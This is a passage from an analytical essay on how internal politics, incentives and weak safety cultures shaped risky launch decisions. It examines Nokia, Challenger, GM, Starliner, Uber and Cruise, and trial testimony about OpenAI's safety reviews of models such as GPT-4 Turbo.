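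The larger claim, that fear and politics ruined Nokia, is much more doubtful. The INSEAD business school's article *Who Killed Nokia?* (INSEAD Knowledge) concludes that the fall "can be put down to internal politics". Lamberg, Lubinaitė and colleagues (2021), in *The curse of agility*, reject explanations based on attributes such as fear or hubris. They argue that a set of choices about technology and organisational design was enough to make Nokia abandon the phone business. According to the University of Jyväskylä's summary of their research, *Nokia ran out of time and patience*, leaders' belief in "strategic agility" led them to reorganise constantly and encourage internal competition, which left product development without a consistent strategy.

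Other phone makers' results also count against the larger claim. Market figures that Vuori and Huy reproduce show that between 2007 and 2010, Nokia's share of all mobile phones fell from 38% to 29%, Motorola's from 14% to 2%, and Sony Ericsson's from 9% to 3%. Unless people at those other companies were equally frightened, the shift from radio technology to software probably explains much of these declines. Among the traditional manufacturers, only Samsung seems to have prospered, and it had adopted Android.

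People tend to explain a company differently once its fortunes change. *Explanations of success and failure in management learning* (Laamanen, Lamberg and Vaara, 2016) traces this through Nokia's history. As late as 2008, management writers presented Nokia's strategic agility as a model for other companies, but after its collapse, writers used the same quality to explain its failure. If Nokia's phones had sold well, people might likewise have seen its managers' shouting as a sign of high standards.

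The two accounts are partly compatible, since constant reorganisation was one of the things that made Nokia's middle managers afraid. The interviews are good evidence that bad news about software reached Nokia's leaders late and softened. They don't show that Nokia would have matched the iPhone if its leaders had heard the truth.

### AI ethics staff who have to persuade

Research on AI companies deals mostly with employees who try to make products fairer or less harmful. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former members of responsible-AI teams at technology companies. The researchers approached more than 150 people. Many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those interviewed would not agree to be recorded. The sample may be missing both people with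 the most sensitive stories and contented employees who saw no reason to take part.

Product teams were generally friendly to the ethics staff interviewed and said they wanted to help, until a recommendation threatened to delay a launch. Ethics staff usually had no authority to require changes, and a former engineer said that sometimes no vice-president would support the team in holding up a launch. Product teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model, when little time was left to change it.

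AI ethics staff without authority relied on personal influence. One interviewee, whom Ali and colleagues call Dave, found out who had the most influence on a product team before he presented his results. Another, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Some of this lobbying would count as politics under the definition Eisenhardt and Bourgeois used, although the staff were trying to achieve what the companies said they wanted.

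Kate's method probably works well for a fault that customers would notice, but it is less promising for a danger to people who will never use the product. It could also leave a misleading record, since someone who reads the file after an accident might find advice about product quality and no sign that anyone had raised an ethical objection.

Ethics staff whose influence depends on relationships can easily lose it, because reorganisations cut them off from their allies even when nobody intends it. One intern had three bosses in three months because his company kept reorganising its teams to try to improve its performance figures. An executive who wanted to sideline a troublesome reviewer could do so by reorganising the reviewer's team, and colleagues would struggle to tell this from a routine change.

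The standard of proof also favoured launching. The same intern had to look for evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it, but he never saw evidence that concrete while he was there. Restricting the feature would immediately reduce the number of active users, while the harm was uncertain and mostly fell on other people. This resembles the case of the product head who answers for every missed deadline but only a tenth of the harm.

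People who pressed their objections felt vulnerable. Dave left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to be the one who had to say a product should not launch, and he saw no protection for anyone who did. Several interviewees thought that colleagues from marginalised groups faced more of this pressure.

A director on the product side of a large technology company gave Ali and colleagues a very different account. He said that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely arose because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Researchers who surveyed only people in his position might have concluded that reviews worked well.

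These interviews concern fairness and similar harms, and they took place before AI companies began publishing safety frameworks. A safety team that tests for dangerous capabilities under such a framework may have more formal power, but it would face the same difficulty wherever it can only advise.

### Following the incentives

If a company sets quarterly targets for users and revenue and promotes people who meet them, a product manager who refuses to delay a launch may be responding to those incentives rather than playing politics. Rakova and colleagues (2021), whom Chappidi and Singh quote, also found "misalignment between individual and team incentives and org-level mission statements". *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (Wong, Madaio and Merrill, 2023) summarises an earlier study by Madaio and colleagues, in which pressure to ship products quickly discouraged AI practitioners from raising ethical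 concerns.

Whether this counts as internal politics depends on which goals one takes to be the company's. The product manager is putting his career ahead of its published principles, but he is also loyally pursuing the targets his boss gave him. Replacing him would achieve little if his successor inherited the same targets. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that it "would have just changed everything" if the chief executive had made ethics or fairness one of the company's main measures. Others doubted that anyone could measure them well, and a poor measure would give people something new to manipulate.

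Wong and colleagues examined 27 toolkits for ethical AI development and found that most treated the work as a technical task for individual specialists. Few offered any guidance on dealing with power inside an organisation. In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

Chappidi and Singh's survey of abandoned AI systems deals more directly with actual decisions to stop, but its evidence of politics is weak. In all nine cases where organisational dynamics played a part, respondents also named another kind of problem, such as poor performance or lack of resources, so no project was clearly abandoned because of organisational dynamics alone.

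A warning can fail even when there is no rivalry inside the developer. One respondent warned that a system for extracting details from leases might invent information, but the client wanted a solution that used AI, and the organisation continued with the system against the respondent's judgement.

Chappidi and Singh's category of organisational dynamics does not include rivalry, career interests or fear of blame. A respondent who believed a competitor for promotion had stopped his project would probably have reported this as weak support from leaders.

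## What official inquiries found after launches that went wrong

Official investigators can obtain evidence that survey researchers can't. They read internal email, compare several people's accounts of the same meeting, and sometimes take testimony under oath. Because they study one decision at a time, they can often follow a warning from the person who raised it to the person who stopped pursuing it. The five inquiries below concern a space shuttle, a car part, a space capsule and two self-driving cars, which are the only AI systems among them.

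### The night before Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida would fall to around 20°F (−7°C) before the space shuttle Challenger took off the next morning. They worked for Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of each booster against hot gas, but some gas had got past them during an unusually cold launch a year earlier. The engineers feared that even colder rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints in time.

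The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed what happened next from testimony. Thiokol's staff held a teleconference that evening with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, argued that the data did not support the recommendation.

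Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, Mason and two other managers then decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of it. One of the managers read their reasons to NASA from a notepad. When a Marshall official asked whether anyone disagreed, nobody on the line answered. Like the committee members in Visser and Swank's model, Thiokol's staff did not show outsiders that they still disagreed.

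Mulloy's boss, Stanley Reinartz, didn't follow his deputy's advice to alert Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle programme from Houston. Reinartz mentioned the engineers' concerns to Marshall's director, but testified that he himself decided not to take them to Aldrich. The officials who gave the final approval therefore didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching. They also didn't know that Mulloy had formally restricted launches because of O-ring damage and then waived the restriction six times in a row. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known everything.

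Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people aboard. The commission traced the loss to a failed joint in the right-hand booster. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had dropped their advice against launching, at the urging of NASA's Marshall center, to accommodate a major customer. NASA was then considering a second supplier of boosters, which gave the managers a reason to please it.

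Thiokol moved Allan McDonald and Boisjoly, who had warned against the launch, to lesser roles after they testified. McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the new recommendation and had told NASA's managers that he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the launch to a board of inquiry. Thiokol restored him only after members of Congress protested.

### Politics or drifting standards

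The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident, that this account misjudged the managers. She thought they had followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, but that the standards behind the rules had drifted, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. Hot gas first damaged an O-ring on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Nobody had expected this, so engineers at Thiokol and Marshall studied the damage, concluded that the joint still had a safety margin, and formally recorded the risk as acceptable. When later flights brought more damage, they accepted it through the same steps, and by 1986 flying with damaged seals was routine.

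Much of the commission's own evidence supports Vaughan. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable continuing to fly at normal temperatures. The project managers at Marshall believed they had ample margin. NASA's reviewers normally expected numbers, and Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern. His case also had an obvious weakness, because gas had leaked past the seals on another flight at 75°F. The Marshall managers said they didn't take the matter to Houston because the launch broke no formal launch criterion, so they could settle it themselves. They also had little to gain from a launch they expected to fail. McDonald's remark about a board of inquiry changed nobody's mind, though it should have alarmed anyone who thought an accident likely.

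Drifting standards explain less well why Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation in half an hour. They had some technical grounds. Mason testified that they discussed tests in which an O-ring had still sealed with a large piece cut out of it. But Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, and that night it had to prove that it was not. The managers were therefore not simply applying their usual standard of proof.

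Mulloy testified that everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring problem and that the readiness reviews recorded it, but the Rogers Commission found no mention of it in several inches of paperwork for the Challenger launch. Managers may have left it out to hide it, or because they no longer considered it a problem.

The two official bodies that examined the accident also disagreed about it. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. The House Committee on Science and Technology put less weight on communication and blamed several years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and its contractors, an explanation closer to error than to politics.

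Lund's reversal offers a rough comparison of how reviewers with different stakes judge the same evidence, which nobody has published for an AI release. Lund judged nearly the same evidence twice in one evening, first as an engineer and then as a manager, and reached opposite conclusions. The comparison is imperfect because he had heard Mulloy's arguments in between. He also said he didn't realise until days later how far his position had shifted. If so, he was not knowingly pursuing his own advantage, and pleasing NASA served Thiokol as much as it served him. So Challenger is good evidence that a powerful customer can change a safety recommendation without anyone lying, but weaker evidence of internal politics.

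The two explanations also call for different remedies. A direct line from Boisjoly to Aldrich would have bypassed Reinartz, but it would not have helped on the earlier flights, when Boisjoly himself accepted the damage. An AI company could similarly come to accept worrying behaviour that its models repeatedly show in tests if no harm follows.

### Committees that agreed and did nothing

The ignition switch that General Motors fitted in the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. Engineers knew by 2004 that the cars could stall, but GM didn't recall them until 2014. By then it had linked at least 13 deaths to the switch, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

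GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why it had taken so long to address its ignition switch flaws. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM’s fatal ignition switch flaws*. In November 2004, engineers took possible fixes to two committees, but no fix resulted. In March 2005, GM closed the file, saying that no solution offered an acceptable business case.

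Witnesses used the term "GM nod" for when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan, then left the room and did nothing, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released*. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others. The ignition switch went through so many committees that Valukas found the identity of any actual decision-maker "impenetrable", as quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*.

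Both habits protect the people who practise them. A manager who nods avoids an argument and extra work, and if somebody later dies, he can say that he supported the fix. His nod resembles a sign-off from an executive who contributes nothing to a launch. Some GM staff also told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any.

One engineer may have had more to hide. He had approved the original switch although it fell short of GM's specification. In 2006 he approved a stronger version but kept the old part number, so colleagues who later investigated the crashes couldn't understand why newer cars had fewer problems. He told investigators that he didn't remember approving the change. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* notes that an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer was the first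 to compare an old switch with a new one.

But much of the delay has an innocent explanation. Valukas, as quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), wrote that GM's staff generally didn't regard stalling as a safety problem, because a driver could still steer to the side of the road. They classed it as an inconvenience, so they could reasonably ask whether a repair was worth the money. For years they failed to see that switching off the engine also disabled the airbags, although a Wisconsin state trooper had worked this out in 2007 and GM had his report.

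Valukas found no evidence that any employee had explicitly traded safety against cost, but he would not rule out an indirect effect. A news report reproduced in *'The GM nod,' 'The GM salute' and a clash of cultures* (2014) quotes him as saying he couldn't conclude that cost-cutting had "no impact" on the delay.

Valukas chaired a law firm that already worked for GM, and Insurance Journal (2014) reported that the chief executive, Mary Barra, and the board had retained him. He found that senior executives, including Barra, had known few details about the switches. Fifteen employees lost their jobs. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety called the inquiry damage control and complained that Valukas had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker design. The finding about senior executives may well be true, since a company where people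 nod and do nothing would keep its leaders ignorant. But it also suited the people who paid for the inquiry, so it needs more support than his unflattering account of the committees does.

### The argument over Starliner's crew

NASA's inquiry into Boeing's Starliner capsule is unusual because nobody was hurt. Starliner launched on its first crewed test flight on 5 June 2024, carrying Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the International Space Station for a planned stay of one to two weeks. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and the crew temporarily could not fully control the capsule. They recovered four thrusters and docked. NASA and Boeing then spent the summer arguing about whether the astronauts should come home in Starliner.

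Investigators interviewed 66 people about how the argument went, according to The Space Review's *We failed them*. Most of the doubts came from technical staff and from parts of NASA outside the Commercial Crew Program, the office that had hired Boeing. Those parts included the space station programme, flight operations, and the technical authorities, who are engineers NASA made independent of project managers after it lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

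*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) quotes the investigators, who wrote that the leaders of the Commercial Crew Program and Boeing conveyed a readiness to undock "which many perceived as premature and dismissive of unresolved technical concerns". According to the investigators, the perception that leaders had already made up their minds "created organizational silence". One interviewee recalled colleagues asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." Some people saw optimistic presentations of data as lobbying.

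These sentences describe how the leaders appeared to others. The investigators did not find that anyone had knowingly put ambition ahead of the crew, and they found that crew safety was the main subject of discussion throughout. Some interviewees suggested a cause other than ambition. Several of the leaders had worked on the shuttle, whose crews often had no other way home, so they may have been used to accepting the risk of returning in a damaged vehicle. Some staff also felt that they had to prove Starliner unsafe when Boeing should have had to prove it safe, which is the same reversal that Lund described after Challenger.

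NASA's administrator went further when he released the findings, telling staff that witness statements "routinely reflected a belief" that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched (Isaacman, 2026, *Message from Jared Isaacman*). None of the other four inquiries comes as close to saying that managers had a personal stake in a launch. But Isaacman didn't say whether the managers believed this about themselves or others believed it about them. He also cited NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts, so a manager who pressed for Starliner could have been serving the agency's goal as well as a private interest.

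Pressure had built up well before the flight. Isaacman counted more than thirty scheduled launch attempts. For 41 of the 60 months before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch date. People who keep expecting to launch within months have little reason to begin a long investigation of a faulty thruster.

NASA did not formally declare the flight a mishap until February 2026, although the financial damage was about a hundred times the threshold for the most serious class of mishap. Isaacman wrote that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the earlier decision not to declare one. The NASA inspector general's June 2026 report, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, attributed the delay to ambiguities in the reporting rules. Both explanations may be right, because people who would prefer not to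 apply a rule can avoid it more easily when it is unclear.

Isaacman had less to lose from being candid than the people he criticised. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that he took office in December 2025, after the investigators had finished, and that he had twice flown on SpaceX's rival capsule. He assigned NASA a considerable share of the responsibility, but for decisions made under his predecessor.

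The doubters won this argument, but the investigators wrote that it took "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. Starliner came back empty in September 2024, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March. Starliner landed safely, but another thruster failed on the way down and left one direction of control without a backup. If the last thruster for that direction had failed too, anyone aboard would have died, so the safe landing doesn't show that the doubters were too cautious.

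Unlike Boisjoly, the doubters worked for offices independent of the programme's managers and could point to another way home, so leaders could refuse the risk without stranding anyone. NASA still wants a second supplier after the inquiry. Dodson (2026), in *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans*, announced additional crewed missions, although Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that no astronauts will board Starliner before 2028.

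### Uber's disabled brakes

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes several layers of protection that failed together.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software registered an emergency, it held back hard braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because the software raised too many false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash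 and found that its braking would have prevented the collision in 17. The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was watching a video on her phone. Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one a few months before.

People at Uber had reason to worry, because the company's test cars had already been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, most of them minor, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. But the self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, so nobody's main job was to collect such reports and act on them. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver*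 (2019) reported.

A weak safety culture is different from internal politics. The board's account shows warnings that nobody took responsibility for, but it doesn't show anyone suppressing them for personal gain. The board's job is to find causes and prevent a repetition, so it had little reason to ask whether anyone was seeking a promotion.

Journalists reported that part of the story, mostly from unnamed insiders. Within a week of the crash, Daisuke Wakabayashi reported in The New York Times that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had considered closing the self-driving unit. He also reported that Khosrowshahi planned to ride in one of its cars that April and that staff were working hard to give him a smooth trip. In November 2018, Julie Bort of Business Insider described infighting in the unit and a message that set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride. She reported that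 two days after the message, engineers announced they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency.

If engineers weakened the brakes so that the boss would enjoy his ride and keep the unit open, concern for their own position influenced a safety decision. But they also had a sound engineering reason to suppress false alarms, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag can cause a crash behind it. We can't tell from the order of the two messages which reason mattered more. The insiders also spoke after a death, when each had reason to blame someone else.

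Five days before Herzberg died, Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed executives and lawyers at Uber to warn that the cars were regularly having accidents and to urge the company to scale back testing. Amir Efrati of The Information published the email, which is stronger than other press evidence because it was written before the crash. It proves that the warning reached senior people, but not why they hadn't acted on it within five days.

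Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, people likewise punished the person who made the final decision much more than the person who had delegated it. Unlike the delegates in the experiment, the operator had been negligent, but Uber's managers had designed a system that relied on one person paying attention for hours.

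### What Cruise told regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm interviewed 88 people and published its findings in January 2024. It found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before or during Cruise's meetings with officials the next day, but none of the company's representatives told the regulators about it. They had decided to play a video rather than describe what happened, and in some of the meetings a poor internet connection interrupted it. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news reports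 that blamed their car for the original collision. They told journalists about the other driver's part in the accident but left out the dragging, even after they had learned of it.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to the public. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive. Ten months later, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine. An inquiry commissioned by a company may accurately establish who knew what but judge their reasons for keeping quiet too generously.

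The episode was partly about release, because Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road until California suspended its permits on 24 October. If regulators had known about the dragging from the start, they might have acted three weeks earlier. Cruise's leaders had a lot to lose by telling them, since the company had only recently won permission to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours.

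An employee who kept quiet to help Cruise keep its permits, however, was serving his employer, if badly. His silence would count as internal politics if he was afraid to contradict his boss, but it is rarely clear from the published findings which motive applied. Because so many people were informed, each could also have assumed that a colleague would speak up, an effect related to the one Falk and colleagues found in groups of eight.

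The silence didn't protect the people responsible for it. The chief executive resigned that November, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives in December.

### The launches nobody investigated

All five inquiries followed a death, an injury or an expensive near-disaster, so they can't show how much internal politics adds to the risk of one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 launches in 1,000 fail and investigators find politics in 12 of the 20. That sounds damning. But politics may also have influenced many of the 980 launches that went well, and nobody has looked into those:

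| Successful launches influenced by politics | Failure rate with politics | Failure rate without politics |
|---|---|---|
| 588 of 980 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 196 of 980 | 5.8% | 1.0% |

The 20 inquiries would read exactly the same in both rows, even though politics makes no difference to the chance of failure in the top row and makes failure nearly six times as likely in the bottom row.

The participants in the Challenger teleconference made a similar mistake with their own data. They compared only the flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear link with temperature, because damage had occurred on both cold and warm days. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, which provided the missing evidence. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 launches at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest launches would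 all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about one in 300.

Hindsight can distort these accounts, as it distorted explanations of Nokia's fall. Mulloy's demand for better data might have seemed rigorous if Challenger had landed safely. Investigators also hear less about warnings that were not followed by an accident, but a manager who receives fifty warnings a year can't tell in advance which one will matter.

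Looking at earlier launches by the same organisation partly corrects for the bias of studying only failures. Mulloy repeatedly waived the launch restriction, and the crews before Challenger's returned safely. The same managers with the same incentives therefore produced both good and bad outcomes, and the weather strongly influenced which occurred. This suggests that a company could learn a good deal by examining its uneventful releases as closely as its accidents. Inquiries into near misses such as Starliner also help, because they can take place before anyone dies.

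Studying accidents won't reveal the opposite distortion, in which a rival or a frightened reviewer blocks a safe system. Governments don't appoint commissions to ask why a useful product arrived a year late. Justified delays also go unexamined. If Thiokol's managers had held to their first recommendation, Challenger would have waited for warmer weather and might well have flown safely. Nobody would have investigated, and Boisjoly would have been the engineer who held up a launch over a danger he couldn't quantify.

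## What sworn testimony says about safety review at OpenAI

In 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and Microsoft. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) lists breach of charitable trust, fraud and unjust enrichment among his claims. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026.

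None of those claims is about release decisions. But Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers wanted to show that Altman could not be believed. Several of the times he had allegedly misled people involved safety reviews, so former OpenAI executives and directors described the company's release decisions under oath.

### The disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

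In 2023 a body called the deployment safety board reviewed OpenAI's models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's account, describes what appears to be the same body as a joint committee with Microsoft.

On 6 May 2026 jurors watched a recorded deposition by Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024. According to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, she testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the safety board. She checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth, she said "No". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board.

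Two other depositions identify the model as GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI announced the model on 6 November 2023, eleven days before announcing Altman's dismissal, so the conversation probably took place that autumn or a little earlier.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave the jury a more damaging version. According to Piedmont Exedra, he contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was answering a hypothetical question, and Murati's testimony contradicts its first premise, that Altman released the model without a safety review.

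The evidence that Altman's statement was wrong is fairly good. Gizmodo's *Anonymous sources detail Sam Altman's alleged untrustworthiness in new report*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that Kwon replied to Murati's question that he was "confused where sam got that impression". The evidence that Altman lied is weaker. Kwon's reply is consistent with Altman making up the exemption, but also with him treating a casual remark by Kwon or another lawyer as a ruling.

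Even if Altman lied, that would not necessarily be internal politics. If he wanted to launch before a competitor did, he was dishonestly pursuing what he saw as the company's interest. Citing the lawyers could also have given him someone to blame if the model did harm, but this would have been poor protection because Kwon could deny having said it. Murati's reported account doesn't suggest that Altman had anything personal to gain by skipping the review.

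The episode shows more about how the review could fail. Murati caught the discrepancy because she asked Kwon, and she had enough authority to send the model to the safety board herself. A chief technology officer who wanted to please Altman could have taken his word about the legal advice, and could later have said truthfully that she had relied on it. The model would then have bypassed the safety board without anyone having to overrule it.

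### What OpenAI's directors knew

Altman once wanted the people who governed OpenAI to control dangerous releases. In an October 2015 email to Musk, a trial exhibit that The Verge describes, he proposed a safety board as the "second key" for releasing anything that could be dangerous. A month later he suggested that the bylaws require the directors' consent before the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

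By late 2022 the directors were not always hearing about releases. Helen Toner, a director until November 2023, testified that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that this didn't surprise her, because she was used to the directors being poorly informed. She took it as a sign that Altman didn't want to help them oversee the company. Shivon Zilis, another former director, said that the entire board had expressed extreme concern. Zilis has children with Musk and his lawyers represented her at the trial, but on this point she agreed with Toner, who had no such connection.

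Altman may have had an innocent reason for his silence. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research preview, and if he expected it to attract little attention, he may not have thought it worth the directors' time. The omission would then be a misjudgement about what directors need to know, but still a serious one at a company whose directors were supposed to put its mission ahead of profit.

*'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) includes extracts from the deposition of Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director from 2018 to 2023. She confirmed six incidents that had contributed to Altman's dismissal, four of which concerned releases. One involved ChatGPT and another GPT-4 Turbo. The other two were Altman's claim that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and his failure to disclose a test of GPT-4 in India that had gone ahead without the safety board's review.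 A lawyer described each incident and McCauley agreed, so words such as "misrepresentation" were the lawyer's.

The claim about the enhancements is the more specific of the two. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* dates it to the winter of 2022 and says Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one of the three. According to Gizmodo, the discrepancy emerged when a director asked for documentation of the approvals. As with GPT-4 Turbo, the problem emerged because someone checked Altman's statement against another source.

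Microsoft seems to have been responsible for the launch in India. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 there through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. A partner company with its own product to launch had gone around a committee that both companies relied on, which is different from an executive overruling his own reviewers. The directors complained that Altman hadn't told them. He may have had little power to prevent the launch, but he could have reported it, and doing so might have embarrassed him, Microsoft as OpenAI's largest investor, or both.

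Passing the safety board's review may not have meant much either. Toner compared building AI models to alchemy, since nobody has a clear way to test whether one is safe. She said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

The testimony that most resembles internal politics concerns who sat on the board. Toner testified that Adam D'Angelo became a more engaged director after seeing GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. In April 2023, Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because his company sold access to language models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner replied that the directors had agreed to exclude only people closely involved with companies that trained such models themselves. Brockman then offered a different reason for removing D'Angelo. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse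 to remove a director who was supervising them more actively. She also said Altman had helped deadlock the search for a new director with AI safety expertise, and had generally proposed candidates from commercial start-ups instead.

Altman and Brockman were protecting their own positions at the expense of the company's oversight if Toner is right about D'Angelo. But a director who sells competitors' products has a conflict of interest, and Altman may have sincerely thought the agreed rule was too lax. Toner was also guessing at a motive, and she had her own reasons to think badly of Altman. She said in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2024) that after she co-wrote a paper praising his competitor Anthropic, he began lying to other directors to push her out.

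### Telling each person something different

Murati agreed with descriptions of Altman as undermining her and setting executives against each other. She was concerned that he would say one thing to one person and "completely the opposite" to another, as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and at the time its chief scientist and a director, gave a first-hand example. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, recorded in October 2025, he said Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run.

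A leader might do this deliberately, to stop his deputies from uniting against him, or because he hates arguments. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* says that Sutskever and Murati had complained about a "conflict-averse management style", and Murati testified that Altman told people what they wanted to hear and put off controversial decisions. A dislike of arguments better explains one of Sutskever's examples of Altman setting people against each other. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions, which Sutskever himself thought unfair.

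The GPT-4 Turbo episode may also have come from a habit of smoothing things over. Altman could have assured Murati that the lawyers were content without checking. Whatever his motive, the effect on a release decision would be much the same. Executives who have heard different things can't weigh the same facts, and they are less likely to compare what they have heard if they distrust each other.

Murati's complaints date back to at least 2022. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated 30 September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which she objected to "constant panic" and to pressure to keep changing priorities. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly, because hearing them from others undermined the company's leadership. She wrote this more than a year before the directors offered her Altman's job,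 so she can't have invented the complaints to get it.

According to the same document, OpenAI's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and Altman thought it didn't matter how the company got there. Musk's lawyers wrote in a filing quoted by Heath that Microsoft had made this sum a condition of its next $10 billion investment. Some of the haste was probably due to pressure to satisfy an investor, similar to the pressure Morton Thiokol's managers faced, rather than to rivalry between executives.

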